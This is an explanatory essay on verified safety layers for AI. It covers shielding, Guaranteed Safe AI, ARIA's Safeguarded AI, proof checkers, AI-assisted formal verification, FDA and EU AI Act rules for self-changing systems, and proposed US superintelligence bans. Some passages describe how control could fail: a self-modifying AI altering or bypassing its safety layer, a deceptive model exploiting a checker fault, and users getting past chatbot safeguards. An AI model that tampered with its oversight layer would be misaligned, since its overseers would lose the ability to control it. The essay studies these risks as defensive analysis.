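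Updating a shield can also disrupt the agent. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a shield that learned its model allowed about as many violations in most environments as one that was given the true model. The agent's reward fell when the shield first changed, after about 1,000 episodes, and recovered as the agent adapted. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that shields helped most when an agent had to learn from a small or poor set of recorded data.

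### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this kind of assurance to much more capable systems, using three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or a bound on the probability that it fails to. In the car example, the braking equation is the world model, "never touch the obstacle" is the specification, and the calculation of 42 m serves as the verifier.

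The AI system itself can remain impossible to interpret. The verifier may check each output before it takes effect, so people need to understand the three components but not the network that produced the output. One proposed use is a laboratory machine that synthesises DNA. An AI system could design any sequence, but the machine would make it only after the verifier had shown that the sequence's risk of harmful use was below a set limit.

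Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot provide this level of assurance. Testers examined ChatGPT for months before its release, and users got around its safety precautions within a day. The researchers draw a comparison with bridges, about a quarter of which collapsed within a decade when built in the 1870s. Better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

They grade each component by how much safety it would provide. World models range from black-box simulators to models provably derived from the laws of physics. Specifications range from the impressions of human judges to a complete account of everything people want. Verifiers range from improvised tests to proofs short enough for people to read. For a strong guarantee, the verifier must at least show how much of the system's possible behaviour it has covered after a finite amount of work. Ordinary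 benchmarks and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke failures, do not meet this standard.

### ARIA's programme

Dalrymple later led an attempt to build such a system at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* puts the budget at £59 million. The programme began in mid-2024 and is due to end in 2027. It initially aimed to show AI doing valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would persuade people to deploy powerful AI only through a verified "gatekeeper".

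In November 2025 the programme stopped training specialised AI models for the work because the team had come to expect that general models would soon acquire most of the necessary abilities (ARIA, 2025). In the revised programme thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann reports that the programme moved £18 million from this training to software tools. She also judges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. ARIA then cancelled a planned call for projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity.

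By late 2026 the programme had awarded £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, with aims ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. It was still building its open-source toolkit for modelling and proof. A team working on medicine supply chains had interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models and begun work with industrial partners. ARIA does not report any AI system running a power grid or supply chain under a quantitative guarantee, the kind of result the original plan promised.

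ARIA says it made the change because progress in AI had refuted its hypothesis that high-risk models might not become openly available. This is a more serious problem for the gatekeeper idea than the slow delivery. A gatekeeper contains only the systems people put behind it, and careless and malicious users will not use one if anyone can use an equally capable model directly.

### Proof checkers and AI-written mathematics

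Mathematics avoids most of these difficulties, and the design already works extremely well there. An AI system writes a proof in a formal language, and a fixed proof checker accepts or rejects it. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a checker needs only a few hundred lines of human-written code.

In November 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI proved within four hours of each other that VP ≠ VNP, which Leslie Valiant had conjectured in 1979. The problem concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, both quantities combine every product that can be made by taking one number from each row without using a column twice. A table with 20 rows has about 2.4 × 10^18 such products. A shortcut gives its determinant in only a few thousand steps, but the two proofs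 establish that the permanent has no comparable shortcut that uses only addition and multiplication.

*Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) puts the formal version of Anthropic's 70-page paper at about 73,000 lines for the proof checker Lean. *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (新智元, 2026), a Chinese news report, puts OpenAI's version at 440,000 lines. Nobody needs to know how either model found its proof, because a model that guessed, contradicted itself or tried to deceive its readers could get a false proof accepted only by exploiting a fault in the checker. The model therefore doesn't need a consistent axiom set, although the checker does.

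The checker can also verify more work than human referees could. In Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude produced 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems in 11 days. Someone reading one line per second without a break would need about 150 days to read the Lean code.

Mathematics is an unusually favourable case because the statement to be proved is exact and a rejected proof does no damage. However, a proof checker limits only what people accept as a theorem, not what an AI agent does on the computer while it looks for a proof, so the agent still needs a sandbox or some other barrier.

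### Cheaper proofs about software

A verified layer is itself software, and proving properties of software long took so much work that such layers stayed small and rare. The usual example is seL4, the core of an operating system. Verifying its 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). Ammann notes that verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter.

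In *Prediction* (December 2025), Kleppmann expected AI to bring such proofs into ordinary software engineering. Strong evidence for this came in October 2026, when Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a collaboration with the company Theorem.

The project started from fuzz tests, which feed a program many varied inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude's task was to prove that no input could make the program crash. The proofs cover 239 entry points, each with inputs of up to 64 megabytes, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Testing could not cover all those inputs. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that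 Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

The proofs took much less labour to write, but they were still long. OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or 33 lines per instruction, compared with 23 lines of proof per line of source code for seL4. The comparison also makes the newer work look stronger than it is. The seL4 team proved that the code does what its specification requires, while most of the new proofs establish only that a program does not crash, and such a program can still return the wrong answer. Claude proved the stronger kind of property in at least one case, showing that the zlib compression code in the Linux kernel conforms to its published standard.

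This makes it practical to verify larger containment layers and to verify them again after an update. But the proofs depend on models of Linux and one type of processor, and someone still has to decide what to prove.

### Safety without an exact definition

Nobody has an exact definition of harm, and a verifier can check only what someone has stated. Wayne (2026), in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, makes the point about TLA+, a language for specifying software designs: "to verify a property, we need to have a property to verify!" One of his examples is the rule that no more than one traffic light at a junction is ever green. A junction where every light stays red forever satisfies this rule. The designers would need to add that each light eventually turns green, and they would probably then think of other requirements to add.

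This difficulty becomes more prominent as proofs become easier to produce. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, observe that the bottleneck has moved to specifications, models and assumptions. In mathematics, Lean likewise cannot check whether a formal statement is the theorem people meant, but specialists can settle this by reading a few definitions. "Never give harmful advice" has no such definitions, because whether advice is harmful may depend on almost anything about the person who follows it.

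Dalrymple and colleagues accept that this is hard and offer several replies. Designers can use a cautious rule that is sufficient for safety but not necessary, such as the 42 m rule. They can also specify the behaviour of a whole system when they cannot specify its parts. For example, they can require a car to keep its distance from people without defining a pedestrian in terms of camera pixels, which is very hard. AI systems can suggest specifications and find cases in which two candidates disagree. Most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the system should do.

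The first two replies are convincing for machines with a limited range of actions. The last is less convincing, because a human reviewer can reject a plan for a reason that nobody wrote down beforehand. Some of the proposal's example specifications are also far from verifiable. The one for a medical AI, that it should diagnose diseases precisely and recommend effective treatments, describes a goal, and no verifier could check it in that form. A verified limit on drug doses would be feasible, but it would not have helped the gunshot victim whom an agent told to rest and breathe deeply.

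### A proof about the wrong world

The 42 m rule assumes that the brakes slow the car at 5 m/s². On a wet road, they might manage only 4 m/s². A car that starts braking at 42 m would then reach the obstacle at 8 m/s, even though the proof is still correct. Similarly, Dalrymple and colleagues mention formally verified computer systems that hackers compromised through physical properties of the hardware that the proofs had left out.

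Their main reply is that a world model should include its own uncertainty. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, then a plan proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)^n

With ε at one in 10,000, this gives about 90% for 1,000 steps but only 37% for 10,000. A car that makes ten decisions a second takes 10,000 steps in less than 17 minutes. To be 99% sure of an hour's safe driving, its designers would need ε to be below about one in 3.6 million, and it is unclear how they could establish that.

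Nobody can predict human behaviour precisely, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having the model allow a set of possible behaviours and requiring the system to be safe under each. They also recommend a monitor that compares the model's predictions with actual outcomes and hands control to a backup when they differ. Guarantees can also expire, so that the system moves to a safe state unless the verifier approves it again. These measures help when the error becomes visible before it causes harm. A monitor might detect poor grip during gentle braking, but it would not detect in advance a flaw that appears only in an emergency. The backup also needs a safe state to move the system into. A car can stop, but an aircraft in flight cannot, and for an AI system that runs a hospital there may be no action that is always safe.

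Dalrymple and colleagues add that all approaches to safety make assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, so regulators can challenge them. That is a real advantage. They also argue that an AI system can reliably carry out dangerous plans only if the world is predictable enough to model. This shows only that the AI system could have a good model, not that people could write that model down or check one the AI system wrote for them.

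### Keeping the layer out of reach

A verified layer provides protection only while it is running. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that a Simplex system stays safe only if the safety controller and the decision module run correctly in every control cycle, and a fault in the operating system can crash either of them. This danger exists even with a controller that cannot change its surroundings. A self-modifying system might also alter or bypass the layer, as Goertzel feared, and the protected layers of statistical gates face the same danger.

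Defenders can reply that a small, fixed layer is much easier to protect than a large, changing system. It can run on a separate computer that the AI system cannot write to. Dalrymple and colleagues also propose hardware that erases its secret keys when it detects tampering, so that a modified device could no longer prove its identity or authorise an action. Such protection is more credible for a pump or a DNA synthesiser than for an agent whose work includes administering the computers it runs on. It must also cover the people who hold the keys, which a proof about the hardware cannot do.

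A fixed safety layer stays sufficient only while the system's means of acting on the world also stay fixed. The car's decision module controls the accelerator and the brakes. If the advanced controller later gains a radio link to other cars, it could cause a collision between two of them even while its own module worked perfectly. The system can rewrite its reasoning without a new proof, but any new tool, permission or connection needs one before the system can use it.

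## Legal limits on systems that change themselves

US medical device rules already separate changes that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has agreed to in advance from changes that need a new approval. For years, the FDA required companies to lock learning software before approval and submit later updates for separate review. This protected patients from untested updates but made it hard to improve the software as hospitals collected more data.

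### A plan agreed before the changes

With a predetermined change control plan, a company gets approval for a set of future changes along with the device itself. The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), replaced a version from December 2024 and recommends that a plan contain three parts:

- The description of modifications lists the changes the company intends to make.
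- The modification protocol sets out how the company will develop, test and install them.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes.

The FDA reviews a device's predetermined change control plan (PCCP) together with the device. The company can then make any change the plan describes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan's protocol. Otherwise, companies generally have to apply again each time they significantly modify a device, according to McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices*.

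A change to the software has to satisfy the protocol before it takes effect, and the company generally can't rewrite the plan itself without going back to the FDA. Engineers usually make the software changes, but a plan can also cover updates that the software installs automatically.

ContaCT is a program that checks brain scans for a blocked large artery and alerts a specialist when it suspects one. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) report in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* that it flagged 87% of scans with a blockage (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 89% of scans without one (its specificity).

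Suppose its maker had a plan that allowed retraining on more scans of the same kind, with a protocol that required every new version to match or beat both figures on scans it had never seen. A retrained version that scored 90% and 91% could go straight into hospitals, but one that scored 93% and 84% could not, because it would raise too many false alarms even though it would find more strokes.

If the engineers also trained the program to detect bleeding in the brain, they would need a new approval, however accurate the program was, because changing what the device is for falls outside the plan. Adding patients' health records as an input would also need approval unless the plan had described it. Feng and colleagues think this kind of change needs special care because what the records contain, and what is missing from them, can change over time.

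Requiring this kind of approval will delay some improvements. An updated bleeding detector might have saved lives while its maker waited for a decision. In return, the FDA has to judge only a limited set of changes, which it can examine before any reaches a patient.

How well the arrangement works depends on how narrow the plan is, but Feng and colleagues note that a company benefits from listing as many possible changes as the FDA will allow. They add that drug and device makers have sometimes changed products for commercial reasons, for instance because competitors find it hard to prove themselves against a product that keeps changing. The protocol therefore has to guard against changes that aren't meant to improve the device.

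### Bio-creep

Drift also occurs in medicine, where researchers who study drug trials call it bio-creep. A company may win approval for a new drug by showing that it is not much worse than the current one. If each later drug is compared only with the one before it, the latest approved drug may be clearly worse than the first.

Feng and colleagues simulated the same process for medical software. They counted an update as acceptable if neither sensitivity nor specificity fell by more than five percentage points and at least one rose. In one simulation, each proposed update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, and the measure that fell alternated. Each update met the definition, but both measures were 1.25 points lower after two updates and five points lower after eight.

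They compared six approval policies and ran each simulation 50 times. The table gives sensitivity for three of the simulations; the results for specificity were similar.

| What a new version is compared with | Steady decline, final | Early gains, then ups and downs, final | Large improvements, average over the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updates allowed | 78.8% | 69.7% | 68.2% |
| Nothing, every update accepted | No better than chance | 71.1% | 79.0% |
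| The first version | 77.9% | 74.9% | 77.9% |
| The latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 77.1% |
| All approved versions, fixed error limit | 77.8% | 79.9% | 75.3% |
| All approved versions, flexible error limit | 77.7% | 79.9% | 75.7% |

Comparing each update with the latest approved version consistently produced bio-creep in the first simulation. Comparing with the first version prevented this, but failed when the software had improved a lot since approval. If the first version had a sensitivity of 70% and the current one has 80%, an update that loses nearly all of that gain can still pass.

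The last two policies require each update to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far. They also use an error budget. The fixed version limits the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any window of 15 time points, and the flexible version raises that limit whenever the software proves clearly better than its previous benchmark. Both policies avoided serious losses in the first two simulations. However, they were slower to adopt good updates, which lowered average sensitivity by about 1.5 to 2 points when every proposal was a large improvement.

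Feng and colleagues designed the steady decline to cause trouble, and they think a real company is unlikely to submit only bad updates. In the second simulation, which they consider more realistic, comparing with the latest version gave the best result by a small margin. The simulations show that a policy's safety can depend on who proposes the updates, and a regulator cannot count on companies to propose good ones. They don't show that approved devices are getting worse. The stricter comparison has little downside, and a company could write it into its protocol.

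These policies control errors only if the data keep coming from the same source and population, so they are less reliable when patients, equipment or medical practice change. In another simulation, every proposed version was worse on average than the current one but looked better at certain times. The policy with the fixed error limit averaged a sensitivity of 68.7%, compared with 71.2% for leaving the first version alone. The follow-up paper *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) looks for policies that can cope with such shifts.

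For some devices, the correct answer may never be available. A blood test for early cancer, for example, affects what patients and doctors do next, so nobody may know what would have happened without it. An update might then raise the test's measured score without improving the test.

Feng and colleagues also concede that their policies cannot control errors indefinitely without giving up many useful updates. They suggest having human experts review the device thoroughly every couple of years, while an automatic policy handles the updates in between. This division of work is sensible because the experts can also check whether the test still measures the right thing.

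### Planned changes under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes nearly the same distinction. Before selling a system that the Act classes as high-risk, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. The system needs a new assessment after any substantial modification, which is a later change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

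Article 43 makes an exception for systems that go on learning after sale. A change is not a substantial modification if the provider had already determined it at the initial assessment and described it in the technical documentation, which must also explain how the system will stay compliant. The maker of the stroke program could therefore retrain it as planned, but would need a new assessment before using it to detect bleeding.

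Article 15 of the Act also requires providers of systems that keep learning to reduce the risk that biased outputs become inputs for later operation. For example, if the stroke program learned only from scans that it had flagged and doctors had then reviewed, it would rarely learn about the blockages it missed.

None of these provisions binds medical device makers yet. The Act as adopted applies its high-risk rules to AI in such products from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to as late as August 2028. The Act's rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, have applied since August 2025. They require developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, and the Act's preamble mentions models that copy themselves or train other models. But these rules have no equivalent of the exception for planned changes, so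 they give developers much less guidance on which self-modifications they may allow.

### Proposals for a ban

Change control depends on people being able to describe acceptable changes in advance and test whether a new version stays within them. Some US lawmakers doubt that anyone can do this for the most advanced AI and want to ban such AI instead. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.

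Sanders and Casar's one-page bill summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines a system as superintelligent if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, could easily be modified to do so, or can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would permanently ban such systems and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules and set up a process for reviewing models. Individuals who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the summary calls "the corporate death penalty".

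Supporters of Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence argue that the possible harm is too great to risk. Sanders worries that a system smarter than people could act independently of human control (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go "either extremely right or extremely wrong". Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely result of the present course.

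A ban also avoids some of the technical problems with gates. If developers may not build the system, nobody has to compare it with its successor or keep an error budget across thousands of updates. But the law still has to define what it forbids, and critics of the bill have focused on that definition.

In Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Del Schlangen points out that the bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once and never defines the term, which refers to AI repeatedly designing and building better AI. The bill would instead ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying any system with even one of six "precursor" traits that could lead to superintelligence. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development.

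Schlangen mainly objects that this definition covers systems already in use. The sponsors said in their own press release that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI and get around restrictions to hack into computers, both listed traits. He also objects that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. This matters because developers often find out what a model can do only by testing it after building it.

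The objection about existing systems is correct if the sponsors described those systems accurately, but it may not count against the bill. Someone who thinks today's leading models are already too dangerous would want the law to cover them, and the bill's pause is meant to stop advanced development anyway. The objection is a stronger criticism of the bill's title, because voters who support a ban on superintelligence may not realise that the bill could also make it a crime to possess a present-day research model.

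The precursor trait also fits the risks of self-modification poorly, because it concerns what a system can do to AI research, not whether the system changes itself. It could cover a model with fixed parameters that helped engineers design its replacement, but might not cover a customer-service agent that does no AI research and gradually loses its safe behaviour by learning from its own memories. It would probably cover AIDE², which rewrites agents that do AI research, though AIDE²'s experiments involved modest benchmarks.

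Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of the AI industry, takes a position between the two sides in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026). He accepts that a temporary pause, perhaps for several years, may be necessary, and he has called for a federal AI agency since 2023. He opposes the Sanders-Casar bill because its ban would be permanent and unilateral. The bill directs the government to seek international agreements and use export controls, but the domestic ban would not wait for other countries to join.

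Other proposals target self-improvement more directly. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, reports that Representative Ro Khanna planned a Human Control Over AI Act, which would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist. In November, Casar posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement), a day after the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI's use in research. Casar then told a podcast that a "skinny bill" against RSI should be a priority for the next Congress and might win Republican support.

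Reason reports that when the interviewer asked Casar how the narrower ban would work, he pointed to the September bill, which does not define recursive self-improvement. A workable law would have to draw a line somewhere between a programmer who uses an AI assistant to fix one function in a training program and a laboratory where AI agents design, train and select the next model with little human involvement. Most AI development now lies between these two cases. A rule based on who approves each change might be easier to enforce than one based on how much the AI contributes, because a company can record approvals, while the AI's share of the ideas is hard to measure.

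The September bill had not become law by early December 2026. Cappelletti thought it was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder AI rules. If it does not pass before that Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.
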